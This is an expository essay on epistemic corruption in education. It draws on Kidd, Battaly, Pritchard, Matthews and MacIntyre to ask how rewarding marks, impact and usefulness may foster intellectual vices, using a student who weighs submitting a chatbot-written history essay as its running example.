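# Epistemic Corruption in Education: Instrumental Rationality, Rewarded Outputs and AI-Supplied Answers

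## What it means to be a good or bad knower

Epistemic corruption is a recent philosophical term for a kind of damage people suffer as thinkers when an environment that favours bad intellectual habits leads them to acquire those habits or become more set in them. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowing, believing, understanding and inquiring.) Some philosophers of education think schools and universities can do this to people, especially where education is valued only for its usefulness and institutions reward finished work. Chatbots have made the worry more pressing because they can now produce that work. The worry assumes that being good at knowing things involves more than having the right answers, and much of philosophy is about what else it might involve.

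### One essay, one mark

Suppose Ruth, a second-year history student, has a week to write 2,000 words on why Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain, in 1846. She could read half a dozen books and articles, notice that they disagree, form a view and defend it through a couple of drafts. Or she could ask a chatbot, which would return 2,000 competent words in about a minute. Suppose also that the marker cannot tell the two essays apart and would give either one 65. What would Ruth lose by handing in the chatbot's?

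If Ruth gets the same mark either way, the easy answers to what she loses by using the chatbot no longer apply. She may not even lose the facts if she reads the chatbot's essay before submitting it, since she will learn much the same list of causes she would have found in the library. Dishonesty concerns what she does to her marker and her classmates. Even if her university permits the chatbot, so that she deceives nobody, the question of what she herself loses remains.

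By one ordinary standard of good sense, she should use the chatbot. Philosophers call this standard instrumental rationality, which means choosing the most efficient way to reach a given end without asking whether the end is worth having. If she wants a 65, the chatbot can get her one in a minute instead of a week. There is nothing wrong with reasoning like this, and nobody could get through a day without it. But someone who reasons only in this way never asks whether a history degree offers anything more worth wanting than the mark. In the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's terms, the mark is an "external good", something she could get without doing any history.

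Most students now use AI in their assessed work, though few admit to doing what Ruth is considering. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates. In it, 94% said they had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier and just over half the year before that. The most common use was to have a concept explained (61%). A quarter had edited AI text into their work, and 12% had put it in directly, up from 8% and 3% in the two previous surveys. In the United States, Dartmouth (2026) surveyed 1,003 college students in September. Of these, 8% said they copy and paste AI text with little editing, while 50% thought their peers do. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026), the working paper on the same survey, calls such gaps "striking". Students have reasons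 to under-report their own shortcuts and may exaggerate other people's, so the true share is plausibly above 8%, but the survey doesn't show by how much. *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that Turnitin, a company that sells detection software, found at least some AI writing in half of the student work it checked. That figure doesn't depend on students' honesty, but it does depend on the accuracy of the company's own detector, and "some" may be very little.

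### True belief, knowledge and understanding

Ruth believes that Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846. Her belief is true, but it would be true even if she had guessed the date, so knowledge requires more than true belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, many theorists broadly agree that knowledge is true belief that is not true by accident. A belief held for a good reason can still be true by accident, as in a case from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. Mary comes home, sees a familiar figure in her husband's chair and thinks, "My husband is in the living room." The figure is her husband's brother, who she did not know was in the country. Her husband is also in the room, dozing in a different chair where she cannot see him. Mary's belief is true and she had a sensible reason for it, but most philosophers would deny that she knew.

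It is fair to ask why the difference matters. Plato raised this question in the *Meno*, where he pointed out that a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa gets there as surely as one who knows it. Ruth is asking the same kind of question about getting the mark.

Understanding is different from knowledge. Ruth can know, from a good textbook, that the Irish famine, the campaigners of the Anti-Corn Law League and the prime minister's change of mind all played a part in the repeal. To understand the repeal, she has to see how these fit together, well enough to say what might have happened if the potato harvest had not failed, or to notice a bad explanation. Pritchard (2014), in *Knowledge and understanding*, argues that people can have the relevant knowledge without understanding, and can sometimes understand without the relevant knowledge. He treats understanding as a kind of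 cognitive achievement, which means roughly that a person has to reach it through her own ability. In *Epistemic Virtue and the Epistemology of Education*, he therefore argues that teachers may begin by helping pupils to get things right, but should move on to developing the pupils' own agency as thinkers, with understanding as the goal.

Most philosophers of education think that correct answers are not enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Education*, most of the major figures in the field's history held that fostering reason is central to education. Croce and Pritchard argue for something close to this in *Education as the Social Cultivation of Intellectual Virtue*. If the goal were only true belief, rote learning would be a sensible method, even though it often leaves students with no supporting reasons and so, perhaps, without knowledge. Students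 who can think for themselves can also learn in new domains after the lessons have stopped. And understanding seems to require the student's active participation, so a teacher cannot simply hand it over.

Alvin Goldman, against the majority, claims that education ultimately aims at true belief, whereas Harvey Siegel holds that critical thinking and rational belief are independently worth aiming at. *Social epistemology and the aim(s) of education* traces their disagreement to the nature of rationality. For Goldman, being rational means choosing suitable means to the end of true belief, so rationality is instrumental even in matters of belief. One problem with this view is that evidence seems to give people reason to believe things whatever their goals. Someone who hoped to be surprised by a film but overhears its ending has every reason to believe what she heard, though believing it serves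 none of her goals.

Much of what anyone knows comes from trusting what other people say. *Philosophy of Education, Epistemological Issues in* cites Goldman's work on testimony to support the view that students should believe what their teachers tell them, but notes that this view fits badly with the ideal of critical thinking. If trusting a good source can yield knowledge, then Ruth might come to know quite a lot about the Corn Laws by carefully reading an accurate chatbot essay. She would then mainly miss out on understanding, and on whatever effect a week of working on the problem would have had on her.

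### Virtues as abilities and virtues as traits

Unlike the other items, the last is a fact about Ruth herself rather than about her beliefs. Virtue epistemology, which began with Ernest Sosa's work in the early 1980s, explains what is good about a belief by what is good about the believer, much as a moral philosopher might explain what is good about an act by the kindness behind it. Virtue epistemologists disagree about what an intellectual virtue is.

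Reliabilists such as Sosa and John Greco think of intellectual virtues as dependable abilities, such as eyesight, memory and sound reasoning. Sosa compares a believer to an archer, whose shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if she shoots skilfully, and "apt" only if it hits *because* she shot skilfully. Knowledge, for Sosa, is apt belief. Mary's belief about her husband is therefore not knowledge, since it is true but not because of her good eyesight. On this view, the chatbot's essay may be accurate, but not because of Ruth's skill as a historian. Critics reply that nobody has said clearly enough what it is to believe something "because of" a virtue. The objection has some force in Ruth's case, since she wrote the prompt and, if she checked the result, used some judgement too.

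Responsibilists such as Zagzebski, Lorraine Code and Jason Baehr think of the virtues as admirable character traits, such as carefulness, open-mindedness and tenacity. Croce and Pritchard illustrate how a trait differs from an ability by comparing being observant with seeing well. A person with sharp eyes can still miss what matters in a scene. Sharp eyes may be innate, but people have to cultivate being observant, and they can lose the trait if they stop. The traits also require a desire to get things right, so someone who acts humble to win the approval of his peers is not humble.

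Applied strictly, this last condition also excludes students other than Ruth. A classmate who spends the week in the library and writes every word himself, but only for the mark, has exercised plenty of skill, but on Croce and Pritchard's account he has not shown intellectual virtue. This may be too harsh on real students, whose motives are usually mixed. A student can want the 65 and also become curious about the prime minister, Robert Peel. Still, the condition implies that taking the chatbot away would not be enough to produce good knowers.

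Baehr's *Virtue Epistemology*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why responsibilists care so much about traits. Being fair-minded or intellectually courageous makes someone a better person in an intellectual rather than a moral sense, and having a good memory does not. Baehr adds that reliabilists have grounds for counting such traits as virtues too, because careful and persistent people tend to find the truth more often. In education, these traits matter more than a good memory does, because they affect what a student will do when nobody is setting the question. According to Pritchard's textbook chapter *Education*, intellectual virtues lead people to seek understanding where they can, instead of being content to know that something is so.

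### Vices, by their effects and by their motives

If there are epistemic virtues, there are presumably epistemic vices too, and the philosopher Quassim Cassam named the study of them vice epistemology. He defines an epistemic vice as a trait, attitude or way of thinking, open to blame or at least to criticism, that systematically gets in the way of gaining, keeping or sharing knowledge. Lists of these vices are long, with entries such as arrogance, dogmatism and closed-mindedness, and Cassam (2017) warns that those who compile them need to explain why they include some items and leave out others.

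In Heather Battaly's *Can Closed-mindedness be an Intellectual Virtue?* (2018), intellectual vices are dispositions that make us bad thinkers. Effects-vices are bad because they produce more bad epistemic results than good ones. *Epistemic corruption and the research impact agenda* (Kidd, Chubb and Forstenzer, 2021), which follows Battaly, gives the example of inattentiveness. An inattentive person may care about the truth as much as anyone, but she knows less because she keeps missing things. Motives-vices are bad because of the wants and values behind them. One example is indifference to the truth, which is a fault in a thinker even when, by luck, it does no damage. A single trait can be bad in both ways. Battaly describes a man called Paul, who thinks that criminals are beyond redemption and scrolls past any article that suggests otherwise. His closed-mindedness sustains a false belief,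 and it may also express bad motives.

Judging a trait by its effects and judging it by its motives can lead to different verdicts. Battaly argues that in a place saturated with falsehood, like the Oceania of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, closed-mindedness would minimize the bad epistemic effects on someone who already knew the truth. It would therefore count there as a virtue by its effects, even if it did not bring her more good than bad overall. Whether a trait is an effects-vice thus depends on the surroundings. Suppose Ruth has a reliable chatbot for life and a settled reluctance to think anything through. If false beliefs were the only bad effect, her reluctance might do little harm and so not count as an effects-vice. But Battaly also counts being kept from epistemic goods one could have had as a bad effect, and once lost understanding is included, the habit looks bad again.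 Someone who judges by motives can ask what Ruth cares about without weighing these effects.

On either account, a vice is a disposition, so one chatbot essay is little evidence of vice. Battaly has an example close to Ruth's, a graduating senior who leaves his term paper to the last minute, looks at two sources and ignores the rest. She treats this as a one-off closed-minded act that gains him a practical good, meeting the deadline, but no epistemic good. Ian James Kidd, in *Character, Vices, and Authority*, lists a willingness to skip or rush the stages of inquiry as bad epistemic behaviour, but he too would be lenient about lapses that come from tiredness or distraction, and he reserves the word "vice" for a stable pattern.

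People are also not always to blame for their vices. Battaly mentions the indoctrinated children of the Hitler Youth, who had bad epistemic motives and values but, in her view, were not to blame for them. Kidd and colleagues compare two dogmatic people. One grew up among aggressive dogmatists, with poor schools and a monopolistic press, while the other had good teachers, open-minded friends and a free press. Intuitively, they say, the first is not responsible for becoming dogmatic. Ruth did not choose the rules that make a 65 worth having. If years under those rules have left her indifferent to why Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, or to why anything happened, she could have a motives-vice on Battaly's account without deserving much blame for it.

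## How an educational system can breed epistemic vices

Suppose that years of working for marks do leave Ruth indifferent to why anything happened. Calling her corrupted, rather than just indifferent, means that her surroundings helped to make her that way. Kidd's 2020 book chapter, *Epistemic Corruption and Social Oppression*, compares this distinction to the difference between calling someone a radical and calling them radicalised. Kidd's *Epistemic Corruption and Education*, from 2019, works out how schools and universities might have such an effect.

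### An old complaint

The worry is much older than the term. Plato wanted artists out of his ideal state, partly because their works gave young Athenians mean and contemptible characters to imitate. In the 1690s John Locke blamed the corruption of the young on the errors of teachers who often meant well but relied on rote learning, which dulled their pupils' enthusiasm and taught them bad habits of mind. He catalogued some of these habits in *Of the Conduct of the Understanding* (1706). "Despondency" is a kind of laziness, a readiness to abandon an inquiry once it gets difficult, and "resignation" is a readiness to give in to whichever opinion one met last. Ruth would be showing something like despondency if she turned to the chatbot because her half-dozen books disagreed, and something like resignation if she then believed whatever it told her.

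In 1792, Mary Wollstonecraft complained that women never got practice in reasoning. Polite society prized docility in women and held that nobody should contradict them in company. But people learn to reason partly by answering others who challenge them. Even if a woman picks up no falsehoods from never being contradicted, she ends up worse at thinking than she might have been.

More recent critics, such as Martha Nussbaum, Stefan Collini and Michael Sandel, also talk of corruption when they attack rote learning, economic targets and constant testing. Kidd objects that they hardly define the word and do not connect it to anyone's epistemic character, so an unsympathetic reader can dismiss it as rhetoric. Sandel comes closest, defining corruption as judging something by a lower standard than it deserves, but that standard need not concern knowledge.

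### The definition

Kidd defines an educational system as epistemically corrupting to the extent that it tends to create conditions in which the people it shapes are likely to develop and exercise epistemic vices. He uses "system" loosely, so it can mean a country's schools, one policy, one teacher, or the mood of a department. The conditions might be practical, like a punishing timetable, social, like a hostile seminar, or psychological, like acute stress.

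An educational system can breed epistemic vices without anyone intending it. Kidd's example is Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose students at Cambridge, according to a memoir by Norman Malcolm, imitated his speech and slavishly repeated his remarks. Wittgenstein prized independence of mind, and his distress at this effect was a main reason he gave up teaching. A well-meaning teacher can thus produce the docility that a totalitarian state might instil deliberately. Likewise, the people who designed Ruth's degree may never have wanted incurious graduates, but their good intentions would not show that the degree was harmless.

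An educational system can be corrupting without corrupting everyone in it. Some students have the self-awareness or strength of mind to resist, and some are lucky. A graduate may therefore be right that university did her no harm, even if the system does tend to corrupt its students. Allowing for such exceptions makes the charge of corruption more plausible but also harder to test. Since a corrupting tendency could leave many graduates unharmed, a critic needs other evidence of it, such as finding more of the vice among people who went through the system than among similar people who did not.

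Kidd allows that educational systems can corrupt to different degrees, depending on how many vices they encourage, in how many people, and across how much of their thinking. A weakly corrupting system might make a few students dogmatic about politics but leave them open-minded about music. A strongly corrupting one, such as the schools of a repressive state, would tend to give most pupils many vices that affect all their thinking. Opposition within an institution can limit the corruption. Teachers with enough integrity can weaken the effects of a bad curriculum, and dissident groups at some universities keep an official dogma from taking hold.

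Kidd's 2020 chapter describes five ways in which vices develop. A student who isn't arrogant may become so under charismatic, arrogant teachers. A student whose arrogance was dormant may start to show it after moving to a school that prizes swagger. Dogmatism about music may spread to politics and science. Someone whose arrogance used to stop whenever people objected may become steadily arrogant once the objections stop. Mild stubbornness may harden into belligerence. In every case but the first, the student already had some form of the vice, so it is hard to say how much the university shaped a graduate's character.

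The same practice can even help one group and harm another. Kidd calls the building up of epistemic virtues "edification", the opposite of corruption. Suppose a seminar tutor gives marks for speaking up boldly. This may build the confidence that quiet students need, but students from privileged backgrounds, who often arrive with plenty of confidence, may become arrogant. Teaching everyone to be modest and cautious might help the confident students and push the others towards servility. A researcher who averaged the results over the whole class might find that neither policy had any effect, even though each had helped some students and harmed others.

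### What the institution does, and what it could change

According to Kidd's 2019 paper, an institution corrupts actively when it promotes or rewards a vice, and passively when it fails to support virtues or lets the conditions for them erode. Kidd's example of active corruption comes from Heather Battaly, who argues that some university policies teach academics to want only useful knowledge. His example of passive corruption comes from David Cooper, who argues that targets leave teachers little room for truthfulness. The women Wollstonecraft describes, whom no one contradicts, also look like a passive case.

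Kidd's 2020 chapter instead calls corruption active when it wears down virtues a person already has, and passive when it keeps her from developing them. The two versions give different results for someone who arrives at university curious and leaves bored because nothing there fed her curiosity. Her corruption is passive under the 2019 version, since nobody rewarded her for being bored, but active under the 2020 version, since she lost her curiosity. The 2019 version seems more useful to anyone who wants to reform an institution, because it classifies corruption by what the institution does.

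Reform may not always be possible. Kidd calls a system contingently corrupting if it has picked up corrupting features or lost protective ones, and removing or restoring those features should help. A system is intrinsically corrupting if its corrupting features are too integral to remove, and it will stop corrupting people only when someone dismantles it. Ruth's case could be either kind. Her university could watch students write, or question them about their essays, and if that solved the problem, the fault lay in one replaceable form of assessment. But perhaps any marking teaches students to want the mark. In that case no new form of assessment would be enough, and the criticism would apply to grading itself, which is a much bigger claim.

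### What a critic has to show

Kidd thinks critics of education should speak of vices only when their concern is with character and when doing so adds something to the complaint rather than restating it. A student who objects to overcrowded lectures gains nothing by calling them corrupting unless she can say what the crowding does to people's habits of thought.

Beyond that, a good corruption criticism should specify four things:

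- who or what does the corrupting, and who suffers it;
- which vices it encourages;
- which conditions encourage them, and how strongly;
- what made those conditions possible, and what would correct them.

The later paper by Kidd and colleagues also lists four items, but it splits the first item of the earlier list in two and leaves out the remedy. That omission seems a loss, because having to propose a remedy makes a critic commit to a cause first.

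Kidd spends longest on the demand that critics name the vice. His example of a criticism that fails to do so is Duncan Pritchard's 2015 argument about technology in schools. Pritchard argues that students develop virtues such as attentiveness and diligence by doing mental work, so they lose the chance to develop them if they hand that work to a device. On Kidd's reading, Pritchard thinks the danger is greatest where schools adopt gadgets eagerly and without reflection, and treat thinking as something each pupil does alone. Kidd is sympathetic, and mentions laziness in passing, but he complains that Pritchard never specifies the vices at stake.

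He thinks this vagueness causes problems. A general charge is less likely to persuade people who like the technology. It is also hard to settle, because a teacher can deny making pupils dogmatic, and without an account of dogmatism nobody can show otherwise. And critics who rely on familiar labels like "arrogance" will overlook vices that have no everyday name, such as the "epistemic self-indulgence" Battaly has written about.

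The advice is useful in Ruth's case too. It would be wrong to call her lazy for using the chatbot if she spends the spare week working hard on her dissertation. Calling her indifferent would need different evidence, such as whether she ever reads history that nobody will mark. Kidd says less about the opposite danger, that a critic who is free to add to the catalogue of vices may always be able to find one that fits.

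### Six conditions that favour vice

Finding the conditions is the part of the job that most needs evidence from outside philosophy. Kidd and colleagues start with six that they expect to encourage most vices, in universities or anywhere else:

- Nobody checks for bad conduct or corrects it, so single lapses can harden into habits. Studies of businesses suggest that regular audits, together with colleagues who expect honesty, help to keep people honest.
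- There are no good examples to follow, or people mock the ones there are.
- Virtue costs more to exercise. Truthful people already risk embarrassing their friends, and a community that reacts badly to them raises the price.
- People rename vices as virtues. Dogmatism becomes "firmness" and rudeness becomes "directness", and nobody sees a reason to change.
- Taking part requires a vice. In Major League Baseball in the 1990s and early 2000s, most players kept quiet about steroids because their careers depended on it.
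- The community admires the wrong people. If the big names in a department sneer at their rivals, newcomers will probably copy them.

Most workplaces probably have one or two of these, so a critic who finds them still has to show that they have affected someone. The case Kidd and colleagues chose to show this concerns academics rather than students.

### Academics and the demand for impact

From 2009, researchers who applied to Britain's public research councils had to explain what effect their work would have outside universities, for example on the economy, health or public policy. The Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise that assesses university research, also assesses this "impact", and Australia was developing similar measures. Kidd and colleagues drew on interviews with 50 academics in the two countries, held between 2012 and 2014 as part of the doctoral research of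 Jennifer Chubb, one of the three co-authors. Chubb recruited the academics through the research offices of two research-intensive universities. They were mid-career or senior, came from across the arts and sciences, and had written grant applications. The interviews, each 30 to 60 minutes long, covered the challenges of the impact agenda, including how it related to academic freedom and responsibility.

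The team looked for mentions of virtues and vices in the interview transcripts and grouped them. The two most common groups were vices of appetite, such as incuriosity, and vices to do with truth, such as dishonesty and exaggeration. Their paper concentrates on truth and identifies three features of the system that interviewees said worked against it.

The incentives favoured inflated forecasts. An Australian academic in the life and natural sciences said of predicted impact, "It's a guess! And people make it up". Applicants also had a reason to hide their own universities' shortcomings, such as missing journals or a lack of research assistants, because admitting them would weaken their bids.

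The forms left little room for an accurate answer. A British physical scientist called the expected story, in which research leads smoothly to public benefit, disingenuous, because no scientist believes that discovery works that way. An Australian social scientist remembered a form on which applicants had to state what they would discover, and pointed out that anyone who could do so would already have discovered it.

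Honesty had also become a professional risk. An Australian in the arts and humanities thought that any academic who had never bluffed or embellished to get a grant would be in trouble with their head of department: "If you don't play the game, you won't do well by ..."

A British physical scientist remarked that a proposal containing scientific untruths will fail, but one containing untruths about impact can succeed. The likely reason is that reviewers can check the science but not a forecast of impact, which would fit the condition that nobody monitors bad conduct. If the remark is accurate, it is also the nearest thing in the interviews to a comparison, since the same people are careful where a reviewer might catch them and careless elsewhere in the application.

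The interviews support part of Kidd's earlier analysis, though Kidd and colleagues conclude that they confirm it. Experienced applicants are well placed to describe how the pressure works, and the mechanisms they describe are specific enough for other researchers to look for. But interviews with 50 people from two universities, who were asked about the agenda's challenges, cannot show how common exaggeration was. The study also has no comparison group of researchers who were free of the demand, and no earlier interviews with the same people. Academics may have been overselling their work for decades, and Kidd and colleagues note that scientists were giving tidied-up accounts of their methods long before the impact agenda. The scientist Peter Medawar complained about this in 1963. The British research councils have also since dropped the separate impact statement, so the interviews describe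 an early version of the system.

An academic who exaggerates on a form has acted untruthfully, but that alone does not amount to a vice of character. The interviewee who talked about playing the game also called the situation deplorable, and people who have stopped caring about the truth do not usually complain about having to bend it. So the interviews are better evidence that a system can make people act against a virtue than that it can destroy it. The system may also destroy the virtue over time, but finding out would require interviewing the same people again years later.

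Extending the findings from academics to students requires a further inference. Kidd expects students to be the usual victims of corruption in education, because their characters are still forming. A student with an essay to hand in is in something like the applicant's position, since the essay is rewarded and there is little checking of how it was produced. But this is only an analogy, and the sample included no students.

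### Matthews's amendments

*Corrupted* (Matthews, 2023), a doctoral thesis that Kidd helped to supervise, keeps the idea of epistemic corruption but revises much of the account, including its treatment of strength. Kidd's 2020 chapter describes strongly corrupting conditions as those that corrupt people more reliably. Matthews thinks that strength and reliability can vary independently. Wittgenstein reliably made his students servile, but only in their academic work, so his influence was reliable but not very deep. If instead most of his students had been immune, but one who was desperate to fit in at Cambridge had copied him and ended up deferring to other people about everything, his influence would have been unreliable but, for that student, severe. The difference matters to anyone looking for corruption in universities, because a survey could probably detect a practice that made nearly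 every student a little careless with sources, but could easily miss one that left one student in a hundred incurious for life.

Matthews also has a different picture of how vices form. On this view, character builds up piecemeal from people's attitudes towards particular things, so the same person can be dogged about puzzles and lazy about fixing the car. An institution can therefore do damage well before anyone has a vice, by worsening a student's attitude to inquiry. It can also leave her virtues intact but weaken her sense of when to use them. Matthews takes this second possibility from Casey Johnson, who argued in 2020 that test-based schooling in the United States keeps many pupils from realising that a classroom is a place for curiosity, though they may be curious everywhere else. Ruth could easily be one of these pupils if she listens to history podcasts on the bus and thinks of essays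 as paperwork. A critic who looked only for vices might miss the harm her education had done.

Passive corruption gives Matthews more trouble. If failing to encourage epistemic virtues is enough to corrupt, then a cricket club is corrupting, since it does nothing to encourage curiosity. Counting only places devoted to learning does not solve the problem. A journalism course that trains students to be accurate and brave may leave little room for creativity or humility, but it would be odd to call it corrupting for that reason. Matthews compares passive corruption to cracks in a road. Cracks are everywhere and drivers can ignore most of them, but potholes damage cars, so critics should worry about the potholes. This is sensible as far as it goes, but it leaves open how serious a failure must be before critics should worry about it.

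Another amendment concerns institutions. Critics often call a university itself dogmatic or incurious, as if it had a mind, and the philosopher Miranda Fricker has defended a similar view. She argues that an institution has an "ethos", which consists of the values its members jointly commit themselves to and how reliably they act on them. Matthews thinks this account works for small, close-knit bodies but doubts it for large ones, because people can make a joint commitment only if they know of one another's willingness, and in a big organisation they often do not. Fricker's own example is the BBC in the 1970s and 1980s, where departments did not share complaints about the entertainer Jimmy Savile, who was committing sexual crimes there. Members can also drop a joint commitment quickly if they all agree, whereas habits take longer to lose.

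Matthews concludes that explaining why institutions think badly requires looking at their structure and politics as well as their vices. Kidd's definition is largely compatible with this, because it requires students or teachers to have characters that can go wrong, but does not require the policy or timetable that harms them to have a character.

Finally, Matthews rejects the "deficiency thesis", the assumption many philosophers have made that vice involves a lack of skill. On that view, a closed-minded person is bad at seeing things from other points of view. But someone who is closed-minded about politics may be good at taking up other viewpoints, and may do so on every other subject. Some vices also bring skills with them, such as lying convincingly or burying awkward evidence, and a corrupting institution can give people regular practice in these. The impact interviews are a good example,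 since making a guess about the future sound convincing to a funding panel must take some skill. If Matthews is right, students could be getting better at producing assessed work while their university was corrupting them, and a critic would have to find out which skills had improved.

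## How rewarding usefulness and output changes what learners value

Almost everyone who pays for education, from parents to finance ministers, expects it to be useful. So does Ruth, who wants a job after her degree. Critics who talk about corruption often treat this expectation as the root of the trouble, but it takes several steps to get from the modest claim that education should be useful to the serious claim that it damages people as knowers.

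### Suspicion of useful thinking

Social theorists have long worried about purely instrumental thinking. Early in the twentieth century, the sociologist Max Weber distinguished acting efficiently to get a result from acting on a value held for its own sake, and he thought efficient calculation was taking over more and more of modern life. The philosopher Max Horkheimer complained in *Eclipse of Reason* (1947) that people had come to use "reason" only for skill in finding means, so they could no longer call one end more reasonable than another. *The Mechanical Yes-Man* (2025), an essay on AI in universities, borrows the education theorist Gert Biesta's word "learnification" for a similar change, in which universities talk about acquiring skills and competencies and stop asking what students should learn or why.

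A society could lose the habit of arguing about ends, though, and still produce curious historians. The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott came closer to a charge of corruption. In 1971 he defined corrupting a thing as treating it in ways that tend to deprive it of its character, meaning its essential features. Kidd adds that this works as a criticism only if the lost features were good ones. On Oakeshott's definition, a university would corrupt history by teaching it as practice in writing reports. A Liberty Fund (2024) essay in this spirit makes fun of colleges for promising to teach students to think "outside the box". It argues that these colleges have either misunderstood liberal education or corrupted it for success and money.

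But a subject can be corrupted without corrupting the student. Ruth might take a badly corrupted history course and finish it as curious as she started.

### Battaly's argument about insensibility

In 2013, Heather Battaly named a vice that policies built on usefulness might encourage. *The Teaching Excellence Framework, Epistemic Insensibility, and the Question of Purpose* (Forstenzer, 2019) sets out her argument in detail.

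Battaly starts from Aristotle, who thought that vicious people regularly choose bad actions because they have a false idea of what is good. He also placed each virtue between two vices. A temperate person enjoys food, drink and sex in the right amounts, a self-indulgent person wants too much of them, and an "insensible" person wants too little. Battaly applies this to knowledge, calling someone epistemically insensible if she consistently fails to want, seek out or enjoy knowledge worth having, or does so too rarely, because she undervalues the pleasure of it. So Ruth is not insensible for having no interest in how many bricks there are in the Houses of Parliament, but she might be if she has no interest in why governments change their minds.

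Battaly thinks insensibility is much more common than its opposite in intellectual life, since far more people neglect important truths than overindulge in them. To show that it is a vice, she compares a world where many people don't care to learn about current events, history or science with one where people learn a good deal about these things and enjoy it. The first world is worse off in what its people know, and Battaly points out that poorly informed citizens go on to influence policy.

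Policies have no appetites, so she says a policy is insensible if it meets two conditions:

- It promotes a failure to desire, pursue and enjoy some knowledge that it is appropriate to desire, pursue and enjoy.
- It does so because it rests on a false conception of the epistemic good, wrongly treating that knowledge as not good, or not good enough.

Battaly argues only that some conceptions of which knowledge is worth having are too narrow to be true, so she does not need the complete theory that the second condition seems to require.

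Battaly's clearest case is the "Seven Breakthrough Solutions", a set of reforms that Texas Republicans proposed for public universities. One of them would have split the research budget from the teaching budget and used state money to support "valuable research", defined as research that attracts funds from government, business or private donors. Battaly asks whether work on the Higgs boson, Byron's poetry or four-dimensionalism (a theory about how objects persist through time) would count as valuable. Under that definition, it would count only if someone outside the university paid for it.

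Battaly's milder case is the UK's Research Excellence Framework, or REF. Under its 2014 rules, publications accounted for 65% of a department's result, impact outside academia for 20% and the research environment for 15%. Researchers could not count their effect on students or colleagues at their own university, and the impact had to come within twenty years of the research. Battaly, like Stefan Collini, objects that the REF makes impact part of the *quality* of research. If two departments have equally good ideas, the REF rates the one with the more marketable ideas as the better research department. A funder could pay extra for useful work without making any claim about the quality of other research.

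Battaly points out that, on some reasonable theories, knowledge is valuable for more than its usefulness. She also thinks that pragmatists such as William James and John Dewey, who tied the value of true beliefs to their usefulness, would have had no reason to stop counting usefulness after twenty years or to leave out students.

This seems right about the conception of value, and so about the second condition. The first condition is less certain. Forstenzer notes that Battaly assumes, without much exploration, that how a system rewards people for producing knowledge affects how they want and enjoy it. He agrees with her, but a physicist could fill in the impact forms each time and still love studying the Higgs boson.

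### Can a policy have a vice?

A more basic objection is that calling a policy insensible is a category mistake, because only people, such as the policymakers, can have vices. Kidd replies that people properly call laws and institutions cruel or unjust, and that they could mean three things by this. Slavery is cruel because it promotes cruelty, requires slave-owners to be cruel, and could attract only people who have some leaning towards cruelty or are very ignorant. Likewise, a research policy might promote insensibility, require it, or attract only people who are at least drifting towards it.

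Battaly herself replies that a policy needs only the features that define a vice in order to have it, which for insensibility are her two conditions. It does not have to share a vicious person's other features, such as habits of perception, and the people who wrote it do not have to be insensible themselves.

The replies make sense of the phrase, but they don't all fit the REF. Kidd says the REF encourages academics to exercise insensibility "unless resisted", which is weaker than requiring it. A minister could also favour the REF on the grounds that taxpayers fund the research and deserve something back, without being indifferent to physics. The remaining reply is that a policy is insensible because it promotes insensibility, and someone would have to find out whether the REF does.

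Forstenzer tries to get closer to learners by applying Battaly's conditions to a policy about teaching. The Teaching Excellence Framework (TEF) rated universities gold, silver or bronze, and taking part in its first round allowed English universities to raise their yearly fee from £9,000 to £9,250. Of its six core measures, two covered graduates' jobs or further study six months after leaving and carried about 44% of the total weight, three came from a student satisfaction survey and carried a third, and one counted dropouts and carried the rest. None measured what students had learned. Chris Husbands, who chaired the TEF panel, described it as a "measure based on some outcomes of teaching".

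Forstenzer argues that the TEF thereby encourages students to think as customers, who want an enjoyable experience and a return on their money. As evidence that this harms them, he cites a study by Louise Bunce and colleagues of 608 students at 35 English universities. It found that students with a stronger consumer outlook identified less strongly as learners and did worse academically. But the cause may run the other way, since students who are doing badly may start to think about what they paid for. The study also came out in 2016, a year before the first TEF results, so it can't show that the TEF made students think as customers.

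### Truthful teachers and corrupted practices

A policy that affects teachers first may reach students through them. Kidd applies Oakeshott's definition to teachers, and on this account one way to corrupt a teacher is to take away her opportunities to exercise the virtues that make her a good teacher. David Cooper argues that truthfulness is one of these virtues.

Cooper follows the philosopher Bernard Williams in dividing truthfulness into accuracy (taking care that one's beliefs are warranted) and sincerity (saying what one believes). Cooper argues that truthful teaching also requires transparency, which rules out hidden agendas, and fidelity to what really matters in a subject. He imagines a literature tutor who thinks a poem matters for its style or its religious meaning, but whose colleagues press him to teach what it reveals about Victorian gender bias. Even if everything he tells the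 class is accurate and sincere, he is not being truthful, because he leaves out what he thinks they most need to appreciate.

Cooper argues that two popular views of education's aims put the virtue of truthfulness under pressure. "Performative" conceptions judge teaching by numbers such as pass rates and graduate employment. People who hold them don't oppose truthfulness, but they overlook it because those numbers don't measure it. "Instrumentalist" conceptions aim at whatever knowledge and skills the economy or society needs, which makes truthfulness valuable only when it helps. For example, if future business leaders would do better without hearing about the environmental costs of business, their teachers would have a reason to keep quiet about those costs.

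Cooper's third target is teaching that aims above all at students' self-esteem and sense of inclusion. He thinks this can also displace truthfulness, as when an accurate lesson on the origins of life distresses religious students. Even if one doubts the example, his argument would still apply to any aim that outranks truthfulness, not only economic usefulness.

Alasdair MacIntyre explains this more generally. By a "practice" he means, roughly, a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, where people come to share in certain goods by trying to meet those standards. The University of Edinburgh's *Unveiling academic Practices* lists chess, farming, physics and history among his examples. Chess players can gain strategic imagination only through chess or something very like it. Money and prestige, like Ruth's 65, are external goods.

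In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre argues that practices cannot last long without institutions, as chess needs clubs and history needs universities. But institutions have to raise money and hand out status and power, and competition for these external goods constantly threatens to take over the practice. Only the virtues of the people involved, such as justice, courage and truthfulness, prevent this. Corruption is therefore a permanent danger but not inevitable. MacIntyre also doesn't think external goods are bad, since historians, for example, need an income.

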